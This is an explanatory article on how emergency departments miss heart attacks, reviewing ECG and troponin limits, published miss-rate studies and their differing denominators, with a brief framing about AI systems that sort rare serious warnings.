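# Missed heart attacks in emergency triage, and what they suggest about AI systems that sort serious warnings

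## How emergency departments sort chest pain

A heart attack is missed when an emergency department sends the patient home without diagnosing it. This happens in about 3 percent of heart attacks, by one widely repeated figure, and hospitals have found it hard to eliminate. Chest pain is the second most common complaint in US emergency departments, and most people who arrive with it are not having a heart attack. Staff have to identify the few who are, often within hours, among many patients with similar symptoms. AI systems that triage patients or condense long records for busy readers have a similar task.

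*A Real Heartache* (Polevoi, 2012), by an emergency physician in San Francisco, reviews a case that went wrong. A 60-year-old man came in after two hours of burning chest pain that spread to his back and left armpit. He was a long-time smoker, his blood pressure was 192/100, and his father had had a heart attack at 49. This section uses his visit as its example because it followed the ordinary course for chest pain.

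### What a heart attack is

In a heart attack (myocardial infarction), part of the heart muscle dies because too little blood reaches it. This usually happens after a fatty deposit, or plaque, ruptures or erodes in the wall of a coronary artery, one of the vessels that feed the heart. A clot forms on the plaque and narrows or closes the artery. If the blood shortage passes without killing a detectable amount of muscle, the diagnosis is unstable angina. Doctors call both conditions acute coronary syndrome, and a patient can move from one to the other during a single visit.

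Doctors further divide heart attacks by what appears on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A short, normally level stretch called the ST segment follows the tall spike that marks each contraction. This segment typically rises when a clot completely blocks an artery and cuts off blood to the full thickness of the heart wall. A heart attack with this sign is called an ST-elevation heart attack, and the artery needs to be reopened at once. The US cardiology guideline by Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025), *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes*, cites a 7.5 percent rise in the relative risk of death within a year for every 30 minutes of delay. In other heart attacks, the artery is often only partly blocked, the ECG may show subtler changes or none, and the diagnosis depends on a blood test.

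That test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues, sets the current international definition. It requires a rise or fall in troponin, with at least one value above the level that 99 percent of healthy people stay under. It also requires evidence that a lack of blood to the heart caused the damage, such as symptoms, ECG changes or a scan. The definition is somewhat circular because, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge, there is no gold standard for heart attacks that is independent of troponin. The cut-off is therefore based on the spread of values in healthy people, not on a trial of how well it separates the sick from the well.

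### The triage desk

A triage nurse sorts the patient first. Most US departments use the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out as a series of decisions. Level 1 is for patients who need a lifesaving intervention immediately. Level 2 is for those at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. The nurse divides everyone else among levels 3, 4 and 5 by estimating how many kinds of resource (blood tests, imaging, intravenous drugs) they will need, then checks whether abnormal vital signs justify moving them to a more urgent level. The handbook lists active chest pain that could be acute coronary syndrome as an example of level 2.

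Nurses apply the scale inconsistently. The handbook cites studies in which they chose the correct level 59 percent of the time, and *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* gives a range of 56 to 87 percent across the main five-level scales used worldwide. Heart attacks could be missed at this point through under-triage, which means giving a case less urgency than it needs.

For ST-elevation heart attacks, at least, a wrong triage level seems to do little harm. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 4,534 patients with such attacks at 21 Californian emergency departments. Nurses had put 16.1 percent of them in level 3, which is too low for a heart attack. Yet the median time to an ECG order was under five minutes whether or not the triage level was right, probably because nurses in all 21 departments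 follow a rapid ECG protocol that applies regardless of triage level. However, the study included only patients whose heart attack the emergency department diagnosed, so it leaves out anyone the staff sent home with a different diagnosis.

### The history, and why the pain misleads

Next a clinician asks about the pain, which is weaker evidence than most people assume, partly because of how the nerves are arranged. According to *The Pain System in Oesophageal Disorders*, organ pain is hard to locate because internal organs have relatively few pain nerves, and these end diffusely over several segments of the spinal cord. *Immunoregulatory roles of the enteric nervous system in esophageal motility control* describes how nerves that carry burning pain from the gullet enter the cord at the first six thoracic segments. The heart's pain signals arrive in nearly the same place. *Neural Mechanisms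 That Underlie Angina-Induced Referred Pain in the Trigeminal Nerve Territory* describes an experiment in which Foreman and colleagues blocked a coronary artery in an anaesthetised primate and recorded the response of cells in the first five thoracic segments and two segments of the neck. They found that signals from the chest and upper arm converge there too. Acid in the gullet, a sore chest wall and a heart short of blood can therefore all excite the same stretch of spinal cord, which leaves the brain with little information to distinguish them.

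Lung conditions and panic disorder can also resemble a heart attack. A clot in the lung causes chest pain and breathlessness, and is itself an emergency. Some heart attack patients have no chest pain, only breathlessness, palpitations or nausea, which are also common in panic attacks. Painless heart attacks are more common in older people and people with diabetes, and doctors are slower to diagnose them.

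Inoue and Minamino (2024), in *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, quote textbook figures that attribute 42 percent of cases to the digestive tract, 31 percent to coronary disease and 28 percent to muscles and bones. These shares add up to 101 percent without counting lung problems or panic, so they are a rough guide at best.

Pain that spreads to the right arm or to both arms makes a heart problem more likely, while sharp pain, or pain that changes with posture or breathing in, makes one less likely. The staff who saw Polevoi's patient considered his burning pain "atypical" of a heart attack, but research has not linked burning pain to a lower risk, and one British study found that indigestion-like pain predicted acute coronary syndrome. Mills and colleagues now discourage the words "typical" and "atypical", partly because "atypical" is applied more often to women and may delay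 their diagnosis.

### The first ECG

The guideline calls for an ECG, read by a trained clinician, within ten minutes of arrival. The threshold for ST elevation is a rise of at least 1 millimetre in the ST segment in two neighbouring leads (the machine's different electrical views of the heart). The threshold is higher in two leads over the front of the chest, where healthy people often show some elevation. A patient with ST elevation can go straight to the team that reopens arteries.

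Doctors can conclude much less from an ECG that shows no ST elevation. A partial blockage may leave the tracing normal, and changes can develop late or come and go. In a large US registry that Rao and colleagues cite, 11 percent of patients who proved to have an ST-elevation heart attack had a first ECG that did not show it. A repeat ECG within 90 minutes did show it in 72 percent of those patients. The standard electrodes sit on the limbs and on the front and side of the chest, so damage at the back of the heart may show ST elevation only with extra electrodes on the patient's back. Up to one in four patients whom doctors treat as having no ST elevation has a completely blocked artery.

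Polevoi gives a normal ECG a likelihood ratio of 0.1 to 0.3, meaning that it multiplies the odds of a heart attack by that amount. In a group where one person in ten is having a heart attack, the odds are 1 to 9, so a normal tracing lowers the risk from 10 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. The staff read the 60-year-old's ECG as unremarkable, but careful inspection showed minor, non-specific changes. The artery that had closed was a branch of the left circumflex, the vessel for which the guideline recommends adding the electrodes on the back.

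### Troponin and its repeat

Dying heart muscle leaks troponin into the blood, but levels become detectable only two to three hours after symptoms begin and peak between 12 and 24 hours. At the standard cut-off, according to Mills and colleagues, a first sample detects around 90 percent of heart attacks overall, but as few as 70 percent in people who arrive within three hours of symptom onset. A complete blockage can delay detection further because little blood flows through the dying muscle to carry the troponin away. Roughly one in six patients with ST elevation has a troponin level below the cut-off in the first few hours.

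So staff repeat the troponin test. The guideline recommends taking a second sample after one to two hours with modern high-sensitivity tests, or after three to six with older ones, and checking whether the level has changed. A very low first result can rule out a heart attack on its own if the pain began at least three hours earlier. Repeating the test also helps staff avoid diagnosing a heart attack in someone who isn't having one. Kidney disease, sepsis and stroke all raise troponin, and among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three of those over 75 has a raised level, compared with one in 20 of those under 50. A raised level suggests long-standing damage if it is steady and current damage if it is changing.

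The man with burning pain had one troponin test, about two hours after his symptoms began or a little later, and it was normal. Polevoi thinks he should have stayed at least six more hours for a second test and another ECG, which was the standard at the time.

### Admit or discharge

The physician uses these results to choose between treatment, admission, a period of observation, further tests and discharge, often with the help of a risk score or a rapid troponin protocol. In this case the physician had also tried two drugs. Nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels, did not relieve the pain, but a mixture of antacid and anaesthetic did. Neither response is a valid test of whether pain comes from the heart, and several small studies have recorded relief from antacids in people with blocked coronary arteries. But the man's response to the drugs, together with the unremarkable ECG, the normal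 troponin and the "atypical" pain, convinced the physician that the heart was not the cause, and the man went home with a diagnosis of acid reflux.

Two days later he returned in shock, with ST elevation on his ECG. He died two days after that. The autopsy found a heart attack about four days old, which dates it to around the first visit. Polevoi writes that it is conjecture whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved him.

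### Counting the errors

One case can't show how often emergency departments miss heart attacks, and "how often" can mean several things. Suppose that 1,000 people come in with chest pain and 100 of them are having a heart attack. The department sends 600 home and keeps 400 for admission or further tests. Three of the 600 sent home are having a heart attack. The 400 who stay include the other 97 people having heart attacks and 303 people who have something else.

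| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Heart attacks sent home, out of all heart attacks | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
| False omission rate | Heart attacks sent home, out of all patients sent home | 3 ÷ 600 | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | Patients kept without a heart attack, out of all without one | 303 ÷ 900 | 33.7% |
| False discovery rate | Patients kept without a heart attack, out of all patients kept | 303 ÷ 400 | 75.8% |
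| Misses per visit | Heart attacks sent home, out of all visits | 3 ÷ 1,000 | 0.3% |

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Möckel and Searle (2014), in *Copeptin*, report on 3,954 patients with chest pain at a German university hospital, which admitted 47.5 percent of them. Of the whole group, 10.2 percent had heart attacks. That figure includes only attacks diagnosed in admitted patients, so it leaves out any that were missed.

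The same three missed heart attacks can be reported as 3 percent, 0.5 percent or 0.3 percent, depending on the denominator, so it is easy to quote the wrong figure. Rao and colleagues describe patients at very low risk as having a "negative predictive value" above 99.5 percent, which means a false omission rate below 0.5 percent. In the example above, the negative predictive value is exactly 99.5 percent and the miss rate is 3 percent. The false omission rate can look good even if a department does no sorting. If it sent all 1,000 people home, it would miss every heart attack, but 90 percent of its discharges would still be correct.

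The effect grows as the danger becomes rarer. The base rate is how common the serious condition is among all the cases examined. Suppose it falls from 100 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, while the department's miss rate and false positive rate stay the same. The false omission rate drops tenfold, to about 0.05 percent, even though the department is no better at detecting the condition. The false discovery rate climbs to 97 percent, so nearly everyone the department keeps is a false alarm.

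The same arithmetic applies to software that ranks patients by urgency, or to a language model that reads thousands of incident reports and passes on a handful. It doesn't show why those three patients went home, or whether the same causes operate in a machine. If emergency departments, with trained staff and a blood test, still miss around 3 percent of heart attacks, what should we expect of other systems, including AI, that have to find a rare danger among harmless look-alikes?

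## Where the 3 percent figure comes from and what it counts

The estimate that emergency departments miss about 3 percent of heart attacks is the middle of a range, not the finding of a single study. In *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015) write that departments mistakenly send home 2 to 4 percent of patients with acute coronary syndrome. They cite two American papers, which give rates of 3.8 percent (1987) and 2.1 percent (2000), an average of 2.95 percent. According to *Stress Tests Part 1*, an article on the emergency medicine website First10EM, doctors have traditionally learned a figure of about 2 percent.

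Kwok, Bennett and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in *Misdiagnosis of acute myocardial infarction* and found published miss rates from 0 to 27 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a miss. Some include unstable angina along with heart attacks, and some count only people who later came back to a hospital. A few studies count a patient who is admitted for pneumonia while having a heart attack as a miss, but most don't.

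### Following patients after they go home

The most direct way to measure the miss rate is to find out what happened to everyone the department sent home. Schor, Behar and colleagues (1976) did this for patients who came to an Israeli hospital with suspected heart trouble in 1970, long before troponin tests. Doctors sent about half of them home, and 6 percent of those sent home turned out to have had a heart attack. *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Myocardial Infarction in the Emergency Department* (McCarthy, Beshansky and colleagues, 1993) gives Schor's miss rate among patients with chest pain as 7.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) was 5.4 to 10.5 percent. McCarthy's own study found a miss rate of 1.9 percent. Schor's team also reported a rate of 10 percent, apparently for a wider group than the patients with chest pain.

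The 3.8 percent figure (interval 2.2 to 5.9) in the 1987 paper by Lee, Rouan and colleagues also comes from patients with chest pain, so it leaves out people whose heart attack caused only breathlessness or nausea. Nine of the 35 patients with missed heart attacks in their series died.

The usual source for 2 percent is Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*. They analysed 10,689 patients who came to ten US hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms that suggested a heart problem. The patients came in between May and December 1993, according to Abrams's commentary on the study, *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia*. Researchers asked those who had gone home to return one to three days later for another ECG and a blood test for creatine kinase MB, an enzyme that hospitals measured before troponin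 tests replaced it. They followed up 99 percent of patients. The hospitals had sent home 19 of the 889 people with heart attacks, or 2.1 percent (interval 1.1 to 3.1), and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina, or 2.3 percent (1.3 to 3.2).

Some patients were much more likely than others to go home undiagnosed. Across both conditions, the odds were 6.7 times as high for women under 55, 2.2 times as high for nonwhite patients, 2.7 times as high for patients whose main complaint was shortness of breath, and 3.3 times as high for patients with a normal or inconclusive ECG. For heart attacks alone, race and the ECG were the most notable factors. Abrams reports that the hospitals sent home 5.8 percent of Black patients with heart attacks, against 1.2 percent of white patients. These comparisons are imprecise because they rest on few cases, and the interval for women under 55 runs from 1.4 to 32.5.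 The percentages in *Common misdiagnoses of myocardial infarction* imply that nine of the 19 people with missed heart attacks left with a diagnosis of non-cardiac chest pain.

Pope's data are less clear on whether being sent home made patients more likely to die. About 10 percent of people with heart attacks died within 30 days, whether or not the hospital had admitted them. But this unadjusted comparison tends to understate the harm of a missed diagnosis, because milder cases are both easier to miss and easier to survive. After adjusting for risk, Pope and colleagues found that mortality was 1.9 times as high among those sent home. The interval around that ratio runs from 0.7 to 5.2, because the study had only 19 missed patients and therefore about two deaths among them. The data are compatible with a fivefold increase in mortality and also with no increase.

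Christenson, Innes and colleagues (2004), in *Safety and efficiency of emergency department assessment of chest discomfort*, found a miss rate in Canada more than twice Pope's. They followed 1,819 patients who came to two Vancouver hospitals with chest discomfort between June 2000 and April 2001, telephoning them after 30 days and checking their answers against medical records. A patient with acute coronary syndrome counted as missed if the department had neither suspected it nor arranged further investigation. The hospitals missed 11 of 241 heart attacks (4.6 percent) and 10 of 157 cases of unstable angina (6.4 percent), or 5.3 percent of the two combined.

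Vancouver's miss rate may have been twice Pope's partly because the two studies used different methods. In a 2004 letter, *Acute coronary syndromes*, Steinhart, an emergency physician in Toronto, argued that Pope's methods would have produced a considerably lower rate in the same hospitals. The Canadian study left out some critically ill patients who could not consent, and nobody would have missed their heart attacks. It also used troponin, which is more sensitive than creatine kinase, and used later stress tests and angiograms to find more cases.

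In their reply to the letter, the Canadian authors accepted that their rate would probably have been lower, but defended their definitions. They added that all but one of the patients in the missed heart attack group had come back with new evidence of muscle damage, and had probably had only unstable angina at the first visit. If so, the 4.6 percent mostly counts people who went home before their heart attack, when treatment might have prevented it.

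Mokhtari and colleagues' own result, 3.4 percent, is weak support for the round figure because it is based on only five missed cases. They studied 1,151 patients with chest pain who came to the university hospital in Lund, Sweden, between June and October 2009. Within 30 days, 146 of them had a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, and five of those had received a different diagnosis at the first visit. Of the five, one had a heart attack and four had unstable angina. The study also excluded the cases that are easiest to diagnose, because ambulance crews in Lund take patients with an obvious ST-elevation heart attack straight to the team that reopens arteries.

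Five misses out of 146 is too few to give a precise percentage. The exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 7.8 percent, which includes every other rate for heart attacks in the table below. If the true miss rate were 1.1 percent, a study of this size would find five or more misses only 2.5 percent of the time, and finding five or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 7.8 percent. For heart attacks alone, the study found one miss in 97, which is a rate of 1.0 percent with an interval of 0.03 to 5.6 percent.

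| Study | When patients came in | Missed heart attacks | Missed unstable angina | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schor and colleagues | 1970 | 7.7% | not separated | not separated |
| Lee and colleagues | published 1987 | 3.8% | not separated | not separated |
| Pope and colleagues | 1993 | 2.1% (19 of 889) | 2.3% (22 of 966) | 2.2% (41 of 1,855) |
| Christenson and colleagues | 2000–2001 | 4.6% (11 of 241) | 6.4% (10 of 157) | 5.3% (21 of 398) |
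| Mokhtari and colleagues | 2009 | 1.0% (1 of 97) | 8.2% (4 of 49) | 3.4% (5 of 146) |

In all three studies that separate the conditions, hospitals missed unstable angina more often than heart attacks, although the difference in Pope's study is tiny. One would expect this, because unstable angina doesn't show up on a blood test. A rate for acute coronary syndrome as a whole therefore tends to overstate the rate for heart attacks. The boundary between the two conditions has also shifted as blood tests have improved, so some of the people Pope's team classed as having unstable angina in 1993 would probably count as having had a heart attack today.

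### Searching hospital records

Following up thousands of patients to find 19 misses is slow and expensive. Researchers can study many more patients by linking records that hospitals and insurers already keep, and they can do this in two directions.

A look-back study starts with people admitted to hospital for a heart attack. The researchers search for earlier emergency visits, usually within the previous 7 to 30 days, after which the patient was sent home with a harmless diagnosis. Some of those visits will be coincidences, such as a visit for a sprained ankle a week before the heart attack. To account for these, researchers can count only visits for relevant symptoms, or subtract the number of visits they would expect by chance. They then divide the remaining number by the number of heart attack admissions to estimate the miss rate.

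A look-forward study starts with people who went home with a diagnosis such as chest pain or breathlessness, and counts how many are soon admitted to a hospital with a heart attack. This gives the much lower false omission rate. Both designs depend on patients returning to a hospital, so neither counts mild heart attacks that never lead to an admission.

*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022) is the most extensive review of this evidence. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned it from Johns Hopkins University. The reviewers screened 19,127 search results and kept 279 studies, 15 of which dealt with heart attacks and covered 869,711 patients. They estimated how often emergency departments miss each disease and attributed most errors to failures of clinical judgement.

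For heart attacks, Newman-Toker and colleagues combined five look-back studies and arrived at 1.5 percent, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.2. The studies' results differed far more than chance would explain, so the 1.5 percent is an average of rates that really do vary. Newman-Toker and colleagues recognise that their figure is closer to a rate of harm than a rate of error, because it leaves out people who never needed admission. They compare it with Pope's 2.1 percent from 1993, reason that better tests should have lowered the true rate since then, and conclude that the gap is "at the level of rounding error". That is fair in percentage points, but if the true rate were 2 percent, a method that finds 1.5 percent would be overlooking a quarter of the missed heart attacks.

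The review also cites a study that tracked outcomes after discharge. Of 325,088 patients who went home with a diagnosis of chest pain or breathlessness, 508 returned and were diagnosed with a heart attack, which is 0.2 percent, or about one in 640. A Canadian study followed 498,291 people aged 40 or over whom emergency departments had assessed for chest pain and sent home. Within 30 days, 0.7 percent of them entered hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina. The comparable figure in Schor's hospital in 1970 was 6 percent for heart attacks alone. His patients already had suspected heart trouble, so their base rate was probably higher, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

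Miss rates can also vary widely between hospitals. In one study in the review, they ranged from 0 to 29 percent. Abrams notes that one of Pope's ten hospitals missed 11.1 percent of its heart attacks, against 2.1 percent overall. Some of this variation is due to chance, because a small hospital that sees seven heart attacks and misses two has a rate of 29 percent, and might have a rate of zero the next year. The studies with the widest ranges are therefore weak evidence that any particular hospital is unsafe, but they do show that a patient can learn little about a local emergency department from a national average.

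The result of a look-back study depends heavily on which earlier visits the researchers count. *Missed acute myocardial infarction* describes work by Sharp and colleagues, who found that 2,874 of 44,473 people admitted with heart attacks (6.5 percent) had gone home from an emergency department in the previous 30 days. That figure appears to include visits for any reason. The same article gives a rate of 0.52 percent from 371,638 older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, counting only visits in the previous seven days for something that could have been a heart problem. Kwok and colleagues quote 1.3 percent from what appears to be the same Medicare study, probably because that figure covers a broader set of visits. None of these numbers is wrong, but they give very different impressions of how often hospitals make this mistake.

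Most of the studies in Kwok's review report miss rates of 1 to 2 percent, but much of the evidence is old. When Kwok and colleagues searched the literature in September 2020, only four of their 15 studies had analysed patients from the previous ten years, and they warn that much of the rest predates the routine use of high-sensitivity troponin. The newer tests have probably reduced the number of misses. The lowest rate in the review, zero, comes from a study of 1,116 patients in Vancouver, where Christenson and colleagues had found a rate of 4.6 percent. A study of that size can find no misses even when the true rate is above zero. If 100 of the patients had been having heart attacks, the true rate could still have been around 3 percent.

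Newman-Toker and colleagues found one study that tracked missed heart attacks in US emergency departments over time. It used Medicare data from 2006 to 2014 and showed no significant trend.

### Patients who stay in hospital with the wrong diagnosis

All the rates so far concern people whom the department sent home. A department can also admit a patient without realising that he is having a heart attack. In 2006, Graff and colleagues looked for such cases among people with a confirmed heart attack whom hospitals had admitted through the emergency department. Newman-Toker and colleagues report that 25.6 percent of these patients entered with a diagnosis other than acute coronary syndrome. Of all the patients, 17.6 percent were first diagnosed with another heart condition, 4.7 percent with a respiratory condition, and 3.3 percent with something else.

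These patients were safer than someone at home because ward staff could repeat the tests, and they did eventually find the heart attack. But the wrong initial diagnosis still affected their care. Only 17 percent of them had cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors examine the coronary arteries from the inside, compared with 39 percent of those diagnosed correctly from the start.

The highest rate in Kwok's review comes from Chan and colleagues, who compared emergency department diagnoses with final hospital diagnoses at a hospital in Hong Kong and found that 27 percent of heart attacks were missed. This is far above the usual 1 or 2 percent but very close to Graff's figure, which comes from much the same test.

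So a department might send home one or two of every hundred heart attack patients while initially misdiagnosing about 25 more. The miss rate is low largely because doctors are cautious. They can admit a patient when they are unsure what is wrong, even if they haven't thought of a heart attack.

### Heart attacks compared with other emergencies

Among the dangerous diseases that Newman-Toker and colleagues examined, heart attacks have the lowest miss rate. They estimate that emergency departments initially miss 17 percent of strokes (interval 9 to 27) and 20 percent of clots in the lung (17 to 24). For ruptures and tears of the aorta, the body's main artery, the estimate is 36 percent (21 to 52). The highest estimate is 56 percent, for spinal abscess, a pocket of infection that can press on the spinal cord.

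That last number comes from a single study in which doctors missed 66 of 119 cases. The reviewers left it out of their final analysis because they could not separate emergency departments from outpatient clinics. They mention it anyway because it roughly agrees with an older study set entirely in emergency departments, where doctors missed 47 of 63 cases, or 75 percent.

Emergency departments generally miss rare diseases more often than common ones, but they miss heart attacks even less often than you would expect for such a common condition. Strokes are about as common in the United States, and their estimated miss rate is more than ten times as high.

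But part of the contrast comes from how misses were counted. The 1.5 percent for heart attacks includes only people who went home. Most of the stroke studies instead looked at patients admitted to hospital and checked whether the emergency department had recognised the stroke, which is closer to what Graff measured. The review also contains look-back results for the other diseases, so the two kinds of measurement can be compared.

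| Condition | Wrong or late diagnosis in the emergency department | Sent home shortly before admission (look-back) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 25.6% (Graff, admitted patients only) | 1.5% |
| Stroke | 17% | 4.1% |
| Tear in the aorta (dissection) | 35% | 4.5% |
| Ruptured aneurysm of the abdominal aorta | 36% | 3.4% |

In the look-back column, heart attacks still have the lowest rate, but the other rates are about two or three times as high, rather than ten or twenty times. In the first column, the rate for heart attacks isn't clearly lower than the rate for strokes. Definitions still vary within each column, so small differences mean little. Emergency departments seem to be unusually good at not sending heart attack patients home. They have a blood test and a ten-minute ECG rule, and they have worried about this error for decades. The 3 percent figure is therefore close to the best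 result in emergency medicine, rather than a normal failure rate for spotting a rare danger.

### The dispute over national totals

The 2022 review attracted attention mainly for other estimates. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 5.7 percent of all emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, 2 percent lead to preventable harm and 0.2 percent end in a death related to the error. With 130 million US visits a year, those rates come to 7.4 million errors, 2.6 million people harmed and about 250,000 deaths.

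The overall rates came from three small studies, none of them American. The error rate for patients sent home came from a Spanish hospital, and the rate for admitted patients came from a Swiss one. The rates of harm and death came from a study of 503 patients at two Canadian hospitals, in which ten people suffered preventable harm from a wrong or late diagnosis. One was left permanently disabled by a missed heart attack. Another died of a tear in the aorta, and the 0.2 percent death rate is based on that one death.

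Freeman reports in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* that the American College of Emergency Physicians and nine other organisations sent a joint letter calling several of the review's findings misleading or incorrect. They argued that European doctors train differently, so their error rates don't apply to the United States, and that the publicity could frighten people away from urgent care. Owais Durrani, an emergency physician in Houston, added that the data were old, and that if the totals were right, emergency doctors would be among the country's top five causes of death. He also thought the review reflected a misunderstanding of the job, which is to rule out what might kill the patient rather than to find the exact diagnosis. Kristen Panthagani, a physician at Yale, objected that nobody can estimate a national death rate from 503 patients, though she did not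 object to the Canadian study itself.

Panthagani is right about the arithmetic. The confidence interval around one death in 503 runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent, or between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths in 130 million visits. The reviewers themselves called that interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a range of 0.1 to 0.4 percent, based on other evidence.

They replied mainly that they had checked the 0.2 percent against several other sources before applying it to the whole country. In the Swiss study, for instance, 8.6 percent of admitted patients with a significant diagnostic error died, against 3.8 percent of the rest. Among older Medicare patients, 0.12 percent died within a week of going home from an emergency department with a diagnosis that should not have been fatal. And a death rate of 0.2 percent would mean that errors account for 6.7 percent of deaths after emergency visits,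 which is within the 5.2 to 13 percent that autopsy studies suggest.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the estimate as the product of one unlucky patient, but they support it less strongly than the reply implies. Some of the Medicare patients would have died that week whatever the doctor concluded, and the autopsy figures cover deaths in hospitals. At most, the evidence shows that diagnostic errors in US emergency departments could plausibly cause hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, which doesn't make 250,000 a measured figure.

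The miss rate for heart attacks, about 1.5 percent, comes from separate studies with hundreds of thousands of patients and would be the same if the Canadian patient had lived.

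## The view that most misses are errors of judgement

Researchers who study diagnostic error tend to see missed heart attacks as failures of judgement. They think the evidence was usually there, in the ECG, the blood test or the patient's story, and a doctor misread it or gave it too little weight. Newman-Toker and colleagues trace most emergency department errors to inadequate knowledge, skill or reasoning, particularly when an illness looks unusual or its signs are subtle. *Cognitive Debiasing Strategies for the Emergency Department*, a teaching paper, attributes 70 percent of errors to faulty reasoning. If this is right, a more careful reader of the same information would catch many of the heart attacks in patients whom hospitals now send home.

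Croskerry (2002), a Canadian emergency physician, describes the conditions in which these errors happen. Emergency doctors make decisions at a higher rate than doctors in any other field, about patients they don't know and see only briefly. To keep up, they rely on pattern recognition, which the teaching paper describes as fast, largely unconscious and more prone to bias than deliberate analysis. Croskerry also warns that irrelevant facts, such as a patient's weight, race or mental illness, can influence a diagnosis. Heart Sisters' *Signals, noise, context* (2020) describes a woman with textbook heart attack symptoms whose emergency physician told her, "You are in the right demographic for acid reflux."

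### Twenty missed heart attacks, case by case

The best way to test this view is to go back to the records of each missed patient, as McCarthy and colleagues did for the 20 missed heart attacks behind their 1.9 percent miss rate. The patients were among 5,773 who came to six New England hospitals between 1979 and 1981 with chest pain, breathlessness, dizziness or upper abdominal trouble. Blinded reviewers reread every ECG, and the researchers compared the new readings with what the emergency physician had written at the time.

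Doctors misread the ECGs of eight of the 20 patients. They missed ST elevation in five and read slight abnormalities as normal or non-specific in three. Only six of the 20 had a normal or non-specific ECG, so 14 had some visible change. Doctors misread at most eight of those 14, so at least six people went home after a doctor had read an abnormal ECG correctly. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that doctors may have played down such changes because the patient's story didn't sound like a heart attack.

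Doctors sent seven patients home even though they had diagnosed ischaemic heart disease, a shortage of blood to the heart. One of the written diagnoses was "unstable angina", which is itself a reason to keep someone in hospital. Of the remaining 13 patients, four left with a digestive diagnosis, four with chest pain of unknown cause and two with muscle or bone pain. The last three had diagnoses of lung disease, an abnormal heart rhythm and heart failure.

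| What the records show | Patients |
|---|---|
| Doctor overlooked ST elevation | 3 |
| Doctor overlooked ST elevation but did diagnose ischaemic heart disease | 2 |
| No ST elevation, but doctor diagnosed ischaemic heart disease | 5 |
| Neither | 10 |

McCarthy and colleagues conclude that correct ECG reading might have prevented a quarter of the misses, and that admitting everyone diagnosed with ischaemic heart disease might have prevented another quarter. Two of the 20 patients whose heart attacks were missed died, and three more survived a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

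This is good evidence that plain mistakes cause many misses, but they account for half of them rather than most. The ten patients in the last row may include some whose doctors misjudged a subtle tracing and others whom a careful doctor would also have sent home. The missed patients were also harder to diagnose than the patients admitted with heart attacks. Only 25 percent had a history of heart attack or nitroglycerin use, compared with 48 percent of the admitted patients, and fewer had ECG changes.

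The study is also more than 40 years old, and a modern department would have a troponin result as a check on a misread ECG. Staff still misread ECGs, though. *Missed acute myocardial infarction* describes an Australian review of 20 missed cases in which staff interpreted the ECG wrongly on 75 percent of occasions.

### Patients without the usual symptoms

McCarthy and colleagues found no link between missed heart attacks and unusual symptoms. Missed patients reported chest pain about as often as admitted patients did. This fits the judgement view, since it suggests that doctors were missing people who looked much like other heart attack patients.

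Other evidence counts against this view. Pope's team found higher odds of a miss when the main complaint was shortness of breath. *Missed acute myocardial infarction* cites a study in which 65 undiagnosed patients were younger than controls, with more unusual symptoms and fewer telltale ECG signs. In a Swedish national registry, 12.7 percent of heart attack patients had no chest pain. Older people with ST elevation often arrive because of a fall, breathlessness or delirium.

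The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because 20 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. If 15 percent of admitted patients and 30 percent of missed patients had no chest pain, McCarthy's team would have compared 30 of 200 admitted patients with 6 of 20 missed ones, and the difference would not have been statistically significant. The study also enrolled only people with one of the listed complaints, so it would have left out a confused old man whose family noticed nothing else wrong. Pope's estimate is also imprecise, and both results are compatible with a moderate effect.

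Even if doctors are much more likely to miss a heart attack in a patient without chest pain, most of the patients they miss would still have it. If 12.7 percent of people having heart attacks lack chest pain, and doctors are 2.7 times as likely to miss them, they would make up about 28 percent of the misses. The other 72 percent would have come in with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack.

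### What malpractice claims can show

The figure for errors of judgement is much higher in the review by Newman-Toker and colleagues, where 89 percent of malpractice claims over diagnostic error involved a failure of clinical decision-making or judgement (interval 88 to 90 percent). The interval is narrow because there were many claims, but their number doesn't make them typical of diagnostic errors.

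Patients rarely sue over an error that did them no lasting harm, or one they never learned about, and lawyers prefer cases where they can point to something the doctor should have done. A collection of claims will therefore contain a higher proportion of apparent blunders than a random sample of misses. The people who assess the claims also know what happened to each patient. And "judgement" is a broad category that can cover both failing to order a test and failing to see what a test showed.

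Relias Media's *Myocardial Infarction Most Commonly Missed Diagnosis* gives a rather different account, from Alan Lembitz, chief medical officer of a malpractice insurer in Denver. In his experience, doctors seldom miss patients with a clearly abnormal ECG or troponin. The bigger problem is patients whose first tests look fine but who have a heart attack days or weeks later. He describes the classic claim as one in which both tests were negative, the patient died soon afterwards and the family sued.

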